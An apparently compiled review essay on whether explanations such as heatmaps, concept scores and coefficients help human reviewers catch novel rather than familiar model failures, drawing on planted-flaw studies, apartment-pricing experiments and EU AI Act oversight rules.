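# Do explanations help human reviewers catch novel failures, or only familiar ones?

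## What counts as a novel failure, and how to measure whether explanations help

Machine-learning models now help people decide which card payments to block, which scans to read first and which online posts to remove. In many of these settings, a human reviewer sees the model's output and decides whether to accept, reject or correct it. Developers often add an explanation, which is anything shown alongside the output to convey why the model produced it. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) describes the usual hope that people who see how a model behaves will recognise when to trust it and when to ignore it. Few researchers have directly tested whether that hope holds for failures that nobody anticipated.

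*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates human oversight with a hospital that uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in head scans. The tool gives each scan a probability of haemorrhage and highlights suspect regions. Suppose a radiologist opens the scan of a patient with a new type of metal implant, which causes bright streaks in the image. The tool reports a probability of 4% and highlights nothing of note, but there is blood beneath the streaks. Neither the hospital nor the manufacturer has seen this failure before, so no training session or manual mentions it. The radiologist may still spot the bleed. The question is whether the highlighting makes that more or less likely than the probability alone would.

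### Kinds of explanation

The highlighted scan is an example of feature attribution, which scores each part of an input by its influence on the output. For an image, software draws the scores as a heatmap. For a card payment, the reviewer might instead see the few fields with the highest scores.

Concept scores work at a higher level. Domain experts list concepts that people can understand, such as bone spurs on a knee X-ray, and the model estimates each one before it makes its prediction. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, cite earlier work in which predictions about knee X-rays improved after experts edited what the model had produced. They add that such lists do not transfer easily to other tasks, and sometimes not even to other datasets.

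A reviewer can also look at training examples, either those that most influenced the output or those the model places closest to the case under review. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) describes a handwritten 5 that a model classified as a 0. The software retrieved the nearest 0s, which looked quite different from the input, and the nearest examples from other classes, which were 5s. From these examples, an auditor could see the mistake and recover the right label. A handwritten 5 is easy to recognize, though, and the method is harder to use on cases that are difficult to judge by eye.

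*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes local explanations, which concern one decision, from global ones, which concern a model's general patterns. A global list of the features a model relies on across all its cases suits a reviewer who must approve or reject the model as a whole. Written reasons are sentences, now usually generated by a language model, offered in support of an output. They are the easiest kind of explanation to read, but they are not guaranteed to describe the computation that produced the output.

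### Three senses of "novel"

A failure is familiar if the reviewer has seen that kind of failure before, in training, in a warning or at work. "Novel" is harder to define because researchers use the word in at least three senses.

A failure can be new to the model, meaning that the input differs in some systematic way from the training data. Such an input is out-of-distribution, like the scan with the implant, while an input that resembles the training data is in-distribution.

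A failure can also be new to the reviewer, even if engineers have known about it for years. Some X-ray models have learned to rely on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. The tag is a spurious signal, meaning that it predicts the diagnosis in the training data but has no real connection to the disease. This failure is novel to a radiologist who has never heard of it. This kind of novelty is the easiest to create in an experiment, since researchers can plant a fault and warn only half of the participants about it.

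Finally, a failure can lie outside what the explanation method can express. A heatmap shows where the influential pixels are but not which of their properties mattered. A concept list can't show a concept that its compilers left out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the statistical term misspecification for cases where even the best explanation of the permitted form fits the system poorly. Methods that learn their own vocabulary have a version of the same problem. Lee and colleagues discuss sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into a dictionary of features. In one case, a feature that tracked the model's refusals on chat-formatted text did not carry over to ordinary web text. A reviewer who relied on that dictionary would have seen a misleading entry in a tidy display.

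A failure can be novel in one sense but not in another. An out-of-distribution input may trigger a mistake that an experienced reviewer has seen many times. The radiologist's scan is new to both the model and the reviewer, and the heatmap may also be unable to show the failure. If the colours mark only what raised the probability, a bleed that the model failed to register will not be coloured.

Whether explanations help also depends on what the reviewer is looking for. A fraud analyst is looking for an anomaly in the case, such as a new scheme. The explanation lists what the model used, but the evidence of a new scheme may be in a field the model ignores. An auditor deciding whether to approve a model is looking for faults in the model itself, so the explanation is at least about what the auditor is checking. Evidence that explanations help auditors is therefore weak evidence that they help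 analysts.

### Measuring the benefit

To isolate what an explanation adds, an experiment needs a prediction-only condition, meaning a group of reviewers who see the model's output without the explanation. Let D be the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch. The benefit of the explanation is then

B = D(with explanation) − D(prediction only).

Researchers can compute B separately for familiar and novel failures and compare the two. If B(novel) − B(familiar) is negative, the explanation helps less with novel failures than with familiar ones, but it may still be worth having if B(novel) is above zero. In the worst case, B(novel) is negative, and reviewers would have caught more novel failures without the explanation.

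A single average can hide that case. The numbers below are invented. Two comparable groups of reviewers each judge the same 200 wrong outputs.

| Failures (invented data) | Wrong outputs | Caught, prediction only | Caught, with explanation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 180 | 108 (60%) | 144 (80%) | +20 points |
| Novel | 20 | 8 (40%) | 5 (25%) | −15 points |
| All | 200 | 116 (58%) | 149 (74.5%) | +16.5 points |

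If p is the share of failures that are novel, the average benefit is (1 − p) × 20 − p × 15, which stays positive until p passes 20/35, or about 57%. Below that share, an organisation that tracked only the average would conclude that its explanations were working, even though they made reviewers worse at catching novel failures.

The example also shows why good evidence is scarce. The drop on novel failures is three cases out of 20, about one standard error if the judgements are independent, so chance could easily produce it. Each group would need about 150 judgements of novel failures to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop from 40% to 25% at the usual significance level.

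An experiment must count false alarms, the correct outputs that reviewers reject, as well as detections, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every failure. Gaube and colleagues treat the monitoring of AI as a signal detection task, and signal detection theory has a standard measure that combines the two rates: d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a rate into standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose an explanation raises detection from 40% to 60% while false alarms rise from 10% to 22%. d′ stays at about 1.03, so reviewers reject more outputs but are no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

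Many studies instead report related measures, such as over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong output, and error recovery, which is the share of wrong outputs for which the reviewer still reaches the right answer. Error recovery is harder than detection when there are more than two possible answers. Ratings of helpfulness are a poor substitute for any of these measures, because users can find an explanation helpful even when it steers them away from the truth. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which includes a study of 32 people judging product images, defines such explanations as misleading.

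### The case for explanations and the case against

The argument that explanations help reviewers catch novel failures starts from the limits of testing. Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system may fail, or every confound that might make a credit model discriminatory. They argue that if the system can explain its reasoning, people can check whether that reasoning is sound without first listing the possible faults. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) identifies similar gaps in testing by example, which works poorly for rare failures, new kinds of input and answers that a model gives for unexpected reasons. These gaps are part of why alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, want to look inside models.

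In natural language inference, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. On popular datasets, models did well even when they saw only one of the two sentences, so they must have learned shortcuts. Researchers found this by trial and error with carefully chosen inputs. Lee and colleagues argue that a trustworthy method for reading the model's mechanism could have revealed the shortcut without those inputs.

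"Trustworthy" is a demanding condition, and they acknowledge that many current methods fail to meet it. They imagine training data in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to all of these people could represent either "doctor" or "male", and examples like the training data can't show which. The two interpretations have different implications for whether the model is biased, but they lead to different predictions only on an unfamiliar input, such as a sentence about a woman who is a doctor. An explanation can therefore fit every familiar case and still mislead reviewers about a new one.

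The argument for doubting that explanations help concerns the reviewer more than the method. Reviewers need some idea of what good reasoning looks like to recognise bad reasoning. Gaube and colleagues break successful monitoring into three steps. A cue must be available, the overseer must notice it, and the overseer must interpret it correctly, which depends on prior beliefs and experience. An explanation may supply the cue, but an unprepared reviewer may still mistake an odd pattern for a normal one. Explanations may also make reviewers less likely to notice cues elsewhere, because a radiologist who spends time on the coloured region has less time for the rest of the scan.

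In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, lists the belief that explainable AI improves oversight as one of several flawed assumptions. The EDPS reasons that explanations tend to clarify routine decisions but may not expose a model's limits in unusual ones, which can give users false confidence. It cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants. Their accuracy fell when they received a wrong recommendation with a simple, easily readable explanation. The experiment is evidence of over-reliance, but it did not compare unforeseen errors with familiar ones, so it supports only part of the EDPS's claim.

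Neither argument settles the matter in general. A radiologist who knows that a hospital's tag cannot cause pneumonia would be alarmed by a heatmap centred on the tag, even without a warning about spurious signals. General knowledge is enough in that case, and the radiologist doesn't need the list of known faults that the doubtful argument treats as necessary. When a model relies on patterns that no expert uses, the reviewer has no such knowledge, and the hopeful argument is much weaker. Whether an explanation helps therefore depends largely on whether the fault shows up in it and whether what shows up conflicts with something the reviewer already believes. Both questions are empirical, and experiments in fraud review, medicine and content moderation are relevant to them.

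### What the law expects of reviewers

Human oversight under the EU's AI Act depends on a fairly capable reviewer. Article 14 covers oversight of high-risk systems, including some used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to supply these systems so that overseers can, "as appropriate and proportionate", understand their capacities and limitations and monitor their operation with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Unexpected performance is close to a definition of a novel failure. The text also says that overseers should remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, and should be able to interpret that output correctly, taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available". The law does not require explanations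 as such, but a provider could easily cite them as its means of compliance.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them, according to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. For uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, the last milestone in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

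The delay leaves time to decide how to check compliance. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast checklists with experiments. An auditor can quickly tick off that overseers have been trained and that a stop button exists, but neither shows that the overseers catch errors. An experiment can show this, but it takes considerable resources and the result may hold for only one context. The people who plant the errors in an experiment will also tend to choose kinds they already know about, so a provider could pass with explanations that help only on familiar failures.

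### What pooled studies say about explanations in general

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison.

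Newer evidence is somewhat more favorable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to gather 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, and found that the gain over people working alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). They regard this as exploratory, since studies with explanations may differ from the others in other ways and the analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons. The gain is also measured against people working without any AI, using overall outcomes such as accuracy, speed or quality. Explanations could therefore be associated with larger overall gains and still make reviewers worse at catching novel failures, as in the invented table.

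Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, checked which experiments in the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis told participants the correct answer after each case. Only 10 of the papers included such feedback. When participants had explanations but no feedback, the human–AI combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. With both explanations and feedback, it did 0.3 better, although the interval around that estimate includes zero. No study in the set varied feedback experimentally, so the pattern is only a correlation. If it is causal, it poses a problem for the hopeful argument, because reviewers encounter the first instance of a new kind of failure before they get any feedback about it. Explanations would then help only if what reviewers learn from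 old failures carries over to new ones.

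## Finding a model's hidden flaw when nobody says what to look for

A direct way to compare novel and familiar failures is to plant a flaw in a model and tell only some reviewers what it might be. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this with image classifiers in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagined an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis shortly before a hospital starts using it. The engineer reviewing the model doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays, so the failure is novel to them.

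### Planting the flaw

The researchers used three tasks: sorting hand X-rays into five bone-age categories, grading arthritis in knee X-rays and telling apart ten breeds of dog. To make a flawed model, they added a spurious signal to the training images in one category. A model trained on the altered images easily learns to use that signal. On the hand X-rays, for example, they pasted the tag "MGH" onto every image in the pre-puberty category. In other versions the signal was vertical stripes or a blurred background.

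They then checked that the model really had learned the signal. Take the images that lack the signal and that the model does not place in the signal's category, j. Add the signal to each one, and count how often the model changes its answer to j. This share is the spurious score:

score = P( model's answer with the signal added = j | model's answer without it ≠ j ).

A model counted as flawed if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as normal if its score stayed below 0.1 for every category and all three signals. The flawed models therefore depended almost completely on a signal. A real model may rely on a hospital's tag only when the rest of the image is ambiguous, and that flaw would probably be harder to find.

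### What the heatmaps contained

Before involving any reviewers, Adebayo and colleagues measured whether the explanations contained the necessary information. For heatmaps they used structural similarity, which measures how alike two images look. They classed scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Two unrelated photographs score below 0.005.

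Known-signal detection uses a flawed model and an image that contains the signal. It measures how closely the heatmap matches an ideal one that marks only the signal, so a high score is good.

The cause-for-concern measure compares the flawed model's heatmap with a normal model's on an image without the signal. This represents the situation of a reviewer who doesn't know about the signal and sees only ordinary images. Here a high score is bad, because it means the heatmap looks much the same whether or not the model is flawed.

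The false-alarm measure again compares the two models' heatmaps, using an image that contains the signal. If the heatmaps are alike, a reviewer may wrongly conclude that the normal model relies on the signal. A variant compares the normal model's heatmap with the ideal one, which highlights only the signal.

The scores below are for the tag on hand X-rays. All four methods start from the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly.

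| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

When the image contained the tag, the heatmaps marked it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern scores that the methods do not reveal a signal the reviewer doesn't know about, but three of the four scores fit that conclusion badly. Those three range from 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity on the researchers' own scale, so the flawed and normal models produced quite different heatmaps even for images with no tag. Only Guided Backprop produced nearly the same heatmaps for both.

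The conclusion holds up better on practical grounds, because an engineer with one model has no normal model to compare it with, and an engineer who had one could simply deploy it instead. From a single heatmap of a hand with no tag in it, an engineer can learn little about what a normal model's heatmap would look like. It is also unclear how much of the difference between the heatmaps comes from the flaw, since two normal models trained from different random starting points may also produce different heatmaps, and the published tables include no such comparison.

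The blurred background was harder to detect. For hand X-rays, known-signal detection fell to between 0.13 and 0.21, so the heatmaps missed the background even though the model depended on it. Warning reviewers about it would not have helped much, because the heatmaps can't show this failure.

False alarms make the successes with the tag less impressive. On the dog task, SmoothGrad's heatmaps scored 0.76 against the ideal tag-only picture for flawed models and 0.73 for normal ones, so a reviewer who saw the tag highlighted would have learned very little about whether the model was flawed.

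Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found the same problem in a larger test without human participants. They trained models to tell cats from dogs. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another it appeared on half of each, and in a third it was absent. Models trained on the first version learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. Their area under the ROC curve, a standard accuracy measure, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the animal.

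All five attribution methods tested nevertheless highlighted the watermark in every version, even for models trained without watermarks. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the heatmap marked that area, while whether the watermark had predicted the animal during training explained at most 3%. The heatmaps resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the model at all. If this holds for other images, a reviewer who suspects that a model relies on a watermark will get apparent confirmation whether or not the model does.

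### Why the reviewer has to guess first

Concept scores and training examples depend more obviously on the reviewer's guess. To compute the concept scores in this study, someone chooses a concept, collects images that show it and measures how sensitive the model's output is to it. Adebayo and colleagues used parts of the hand that radiologists check when judging bone age, such as the wrist and certain finger joints. When they also tested the tag as a concept, the scores showed that the flawed model relied on it. When they tested only the parts of the hand, they found no significant difference between the flawed and normal models. This doesn't prove there was none, but a reviewer who tested only those parts would have had no sign of the flaw.

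To find the flaw using influential training examples, the reviewer must pick a test image that has the tag and then notice that the retrieved images have it too. Heatmaps have a similar limit, since they can highlight the tag only in an image that contains it. If 2% of the available images have the tag and the reviewer opens 30 at random, the chance that none of them has it is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%.

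Software that proposes its own concepts could in principle remove the need to guess. The researchers tried one such method, which cuts images into segments and treats each group of similar segments as a concept. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

### Warned and unwarned reviewers

For the experiment with people, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 participants and used the dog-breed classifier. Thirty were machine-learning researchers, 21 were practitioners and 52 were unfamiliar with the field. The team randomly assigned participants to two groups and told only one group about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, concept scores, influential training examples or only the model's predictions. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

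The table gives the median ratings. Asterisks mark the conditions that the researchers report as statistically significant.

| What participants saw | Untold, normal model | Untold, flawed model | Told, normal model | Told, flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Influential training examples | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

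Participants who weren't told what to look for and saw only predictions gave both models a median rating of 4, so they were inclined to deploy either. Every kind of explanation lowered the flawed model's median to 3, the middle of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues stress that none of these groups conclusively rejected the flawed model, and call the explanations ineffective for unknown signals. That is a little harsh, because a move from "probably yes" to "unsure" could prevent deployment in an organisation that requires clear support, though it would change nothing where a model goes ahead unless someone objects.

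However, when participants who weren't told what to look for saw influential examples, they gave the normal model a 3 as well. They became more suspicious of both models but no better at telling them apart.

Among participants who were told what to look for, only those with concept scores rejected the flawed model, with a median of 2. One plausible reason is that concept scores have names, so someone who has heard that a tag might be a problem can find "tag" in a chart and read its score. With a heatmap, the reviewer has to decide how much colour on the tag is too much, and on the dog task the tag had almost as much colour when the model ignored it as when the model used it.

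The warning may also have done less than that rating of 2 suggests. Among participants with concept scores, those who were warned rated the normal model 3, while those who weren't rated it 4. The gap between the normal and flawed models was therefore one point in both groups. The gap was also the same with and without the warning for heatmaps (one point) and influential examples (zero). Judging by the medians, the warning made people with concept scores more cautious about every model but no better at telling normal models from flawed ones.

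The same table allows a rough check on whether explanations help less with a novel flaw. Compared with predictions alone, heatmaps and influential examples lowered the flawed model's rating by one point, whether or not participants had been warned about the flaw. Concept scores lowered it by one point for participants who had not been warned and by two for those who had, so only concept scores had less effect when people did not know what to look for.

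These medians are coarse, since a single changed answer can move one from 4 to 3. Participants who were told what to look for but saw only predictions preferred the flawed model to the normal one, which looks like noise. Because the ratings measure willingness to deploy, a 3 could also come either from someone who spotted the tag but wasn't sure it mattered or from someone who just felt uneasy.

### Whether the information is there at all

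Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that some explanations do carry information about unknown signals, but the earlier measures were poor at finding it. To show this, they invented two sets of heatmaps, one ideal and one of random noise. Known-signal detection scored the ideal heatmaps 1.000 and the noise 0.965. The earlier measures also use different units for heatmaps, concept scores and training examples, so nobody can use them to tell which kind of explanation is best.

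Their alternative is to train a second model, a classifier, to judge whether an explanation came from a flawed model. In theory, the classifier's lowest possible cross-entropy loss, in bits, equals one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between explanations from flawed and unflawed models, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. Their classifiers rarely got close enough to that minimum, so they report the classifiers' accuracy instead, where 50% is guessing.

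The researchers used three planted signals: a small square, a stripe, and random noise over the whole image. For each signal, they trained 100 flawed and 100 normal models on simple computer-generated shapes. They then trained the classifier on the explanations of 70 models of each type and tested it on the remaining 30 of each.

On the first set of shapes, accuracy was 72% to 83% with heatmaps, 80% to 89% with influential examples and 71% to 74% with concept scores. On the second set, the classifier identified flawed models 99% to 100% of the time with heatmaps. It did almost as well on images that had no signal and came from categories where the signal had never appeared. Cardozo and colleagues note that a person would find nothing obvious to use in these heatmaps.

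The result supports the more generous reading of the cause-for-concern scores, since flawed and normal models evidently produce different explanations. It is much weaker evidence about reviewers, because no people took part. Unlike the engineer, the classifier was also trained on labelled explanations from 70 models with exactly the same flaw. This made the flaw a familiar failure for the classifier, and nobody can collect such examples for a flaw that nobody has thought of.

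### Searching for faults that nobody listed

In both of these studies, the researchers chose the flaws. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues instead asked people to describe errors that had arisen naturally in a model that detects objects in photographs (*Where Does My Model Underperform?*, 2023). Two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, grouped images on which the model did badly. The images in each group, or slice, are supposed to have something in common, such as broccoli on pizza. Slices show where a model fails more than why, so they are explanations only in a loose sense.

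Fifteen computer-science students looked at 40 slices from the two algorithms and 20 baseline slices, which were random samples of the model's errors. For each slice they saw, they wrote a hypothesis about the kind of image the model did poorly on. The researchers then tested each hypothesis on other images that matched its description, and called it correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object.

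Of the 136 hypotheses that could be checked, 35% of those based on random errors were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. So with a good algorithm, people can describe a fault that nobody listed in advance. But the display marked every image the model had got wrong, so participants only had to work out what the errors had in common, whereas a reviewer of live cases would also have to notice the errors.

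The participants were also easily misled. A hypothesis that fitted most of the images in a slice was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted few. The algorithms look for errors, so a slice may include the model's failures on snowy scenes, for example, but leave out the many snowy scenes it handled well. The three people who saw each slice all wrote equivalent hypotheses for only 25% of the slices, and all three disagreed for 30%.

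In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) gave 18 practitioners with different levels of experience a wider choice of explanations. The researchers built a bird classifier with deliberate faults. For example, it identified one woodpecker species by the cactus the bird sat on and one duck species by the water. The practitioners explored the model for an hour with heatmaps, lists of the features it used, and tables of its errors. The researchers asked them whether the model was ready for deployment and what needed improving, but did not name the faults.

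Two-thirds of the practitioners identified bugs. On average, participants found 3.5 bugs along with ways to correct them. The study had no group without explanations, so we can't tell how many bugs they would have found from the images and error tables alone. The researchers also raised four specific failures with participants after the free exploration, so some of the success came after a prompt.

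Some faults do not cause visible errors. A model that uses water to identify a duck will be right as long as the ducks are on water. Balayn and colleagues report that participants did not think of such hidden failures "except when nudged", although some found them by chance while investigating something else. The nudges made a difference even though a nudge of this kind is much less specific than naming the signal.

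The results also give some support to the hopeful argument. Five participants quickly grew suspicious when they saw "cactus" or "water" in the list of features that the model used across all its images. They needed no warning because they already knew that neither is part of a bird. Heatmaps were less reliable for this. Some participants assumed that any feature the model used when it was right must be sensible, and others settled on a theory after very few images. One looked for evidence that the model relied too much on colour, found it, and did not search for other faults.

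### Work since 2025

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison between reviewers who were told what to look for and reviewers who weren't. Several experiments since the original have tested only one of the two groups.

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) tested only people who hadn't been told about the model's flaw. The model predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam using only their race and gender. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. Each of the 83 participants reviewed eight candidates. One group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a few basic facts about where the model came from. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw those plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar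 candidates. All of the added material was true but irrelevant to the flaw.

When asked about the model's performance and fairness, 12 of the 28 people in the group with the least information mentioned a problem with race or gender. Fewer did so in the other two groups, and nobody in any group fully worked out what the model was using. Participants with all the material followed the model in 89% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 75% in the other groups. The researchers deliberately left out any chart that showed which features mattered, so this is evidence about distracting explanations, but it does show that extra material can make people less likely to find a flaw that nobody has mentioned.

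*Sparks of Explainability*, a 2025 thesis that includes experiments with 1,150 people, reports a comparable effect. Participants studied a classifier's decisions and then predicted new ones. Those who had studied with uninformative heatmaps did worse than those who had seen none.

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compares five common ways of visualising explanations of biased models. The easier a visualisation was to understand, the more bias non-expert users perceived and the less they trusted the model. But changing the design of the visualisation could also reduce perceived bias, and trust then went up. Perceived bias is therefore not a reliable measure of which flaws people would catch.

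Other recent studies make the search easier. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) told participants that the models had learned shortcuts, gave the example of a model that recognises wolves by the snow behind them, and asked participants to mark suspicious concepts. They therefore knew what kind of flaw to look for, but not the exact flaw.

In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) gave eight machine-learning practitioners a tool based on sparse autoencoders. It ranked the internal features behind a prediction and let users turn each one up or down. Seven of the eight recognised that text written across an image was misleading the model, and all eight recognised a gender bias in how it labelled people's jobs. But the tool displayed the correct label beside each image, and both problems were visible in the images. The study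 had no comparison group without explanations. One participant asked for a case that they "genuinely could not figure out" unaided.

Another approach is to have software suggest possible signals so that the reviewer doesn't have to guess them. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes software that looks for sounds that recur in a model's explanations and names them. The researchers planted five spurious sounds in training data, and models learned to rely on four of them. The software clearly described three of the four and raised no false alarms. For the fourth, wind, it reported only a continuous sound. A person would still have to decide whether each reported sound is a legitimate clue or a shortcut, but would no longer have to think of it first.

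## Unusual inputs in prediction tasks: apartments, defendants and biographies

A reviewer who works through cases one at a time has to notice an odd case as it arrives, often after a run of ordinary ones on which the model did well, whereas an engineer deciding whether to approve a model has time to search for faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, studied the reviewer's situation in four experiments with 3,800 people, using apartment prices.

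### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear regression model. Some saw the model's prediction and its coefficients, while others saw the same prediction without the coefficients. Everyone saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and number of bedrooms. Some versions of the model used all eight, and others used only floor area and number of bathrooms.

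In the first experiment, participants practised on ten typical apartments and learned the real price after each. They then priced ten more typical apartments and, at the end, two with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom and $1,000 for every square foot, however few bedrooms there were. Take a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and an ordinary one-bedroom apartment with one bathroom and 788 square feet. Before rounding, the two-feature model's prices differ by

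2 × $350,000 − 62 × $1,000 = $638,000,

and the smaller apartment is the more expensive one. The researchers invented the three-bathroom apartment because no real one in their data suited the test. The failure was new to the participants, who had practised only on typical apartments, but it was well within what the explanation could express. Anyone who could see the coefficients could have worked out why the price was too high.

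In three of the four experiments, however, people who saw the coefficients corrected the model less than people who saw only the prediction. The table shows how much closer they stayed to the model's inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment. The effects are in standard deviations, calculated roughly from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | People | What was distinctive | Effect of showing coefficients |
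|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | 0.19 closer (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | 0.34 closer (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants gave their own price before seeing the model | No detectable effect (p = 0.85) |
| 4, no message | 397 | Participants did not have to guess the model's prediction | 0.37 closer (p < 0.001) |
| 4, with message | 403 | A message pointed out the odd combination of rooms | No detectable effect (p = 0.996) |

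The first two experiments also included people who had no model, and their answers suggest that the prediction alone caused some of the error. Participants who had a model, whether or not they saw its coefficients, priced both unusual apartments higher than people without one. The two-bathroom apartment was real and had a known sale price. People with the model priced it less accurately than people without the model, although the model had made them more accurate on typical apartments.

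Showing people the coefficients did not significantly change how far they departed from the model on the two-bathroom apartment. In an unplanned analysis, however, the people who saw the coefficients gave less accurate final prices. The harm may be larger for more unusual inputs, as the researchers predicted before the second experiment, but two apartments are too few to establish that.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two possible causes of the harm. In the first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's prediction before seeing it. Those who saw the coefficients guessed well, so they may have become attached to a price that was too high. The coefficients may also have distracted them from the apartment itself. The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step and the harm remained, which is evidence that guessing wasn't the only cause. The third experiment is consistent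 with distraction, because participants had already looked at each apartment and named a price before they knew there was a model.

The fourth experiment tested the attention account more directly with a message in red that noted the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked participants to consider it. The message led people to correct the model more, and showing the coefficients alongside it no longer did any harm. The result was less clear for a second invented apartment, which had three bathrooms in only 350 square feet. With the message, the effect of the coefficients fell from about 0.35 to 0.16 standard deviations, a change small enough to be chance.

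This experiment comes close to comparing novel failures with familiar ones. Without the message, when the failure was novel, people who saw the explanation did worse than people who saw only the predictions. With the message, which made the problem familiar, the two groups did about equally well. The message helped both groups.

People can write such a message only about a problem they have already noticed. Software can still flag an input as unusual without identifying what is wrong with it, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to do so. Park et al. (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, similarly turned a measure of how far an input was from the training data into a confidence score. Participants making medical decisions used the results with high scores and disregarded those with low ones. A flag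 like this can catch a failure that nobody foresaw if the software detects that the input is unusual, but it will miss a new kind of mistake on an ordinary-looking input.

The coefficients distracted people who were pricing apartments, but they helped the researchers find ways to make the model fail. The researchers designed the odd apartments after looking at the model and seeing that it overvalued extra bathrooms. They note that this would have been harder with an opaque model.

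All participants were laypeople recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and every experiment used the same kind of model and the same city. An estate agent would probably have noticed the third bathroom without a message pointing it out.

### Young defendants and short biographies

A single invented apartment is a narrow test of unusual inputs. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples...*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) used a whole group of real cases that differed from the model's training data. They believed they were the first to include such a shift in experiments on AI-assisted decisions, and a later experiment on content moderation also included one. Most earlier studies had tested models on data resembling their training data, where models perform best. Liu and colleagues expected people to contribute more when the cases differed from the training data.

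The study used three datasets. ICPSR covers 40,551 US defendants released before trial, and participants predicted whether each one was rearrested or missed a court date. COMPAS covers 7,214 defendants, and participants predicted whether each one reoffended within two years. BIOS contains 205,360 online biographies, and participants predicted whether each person was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

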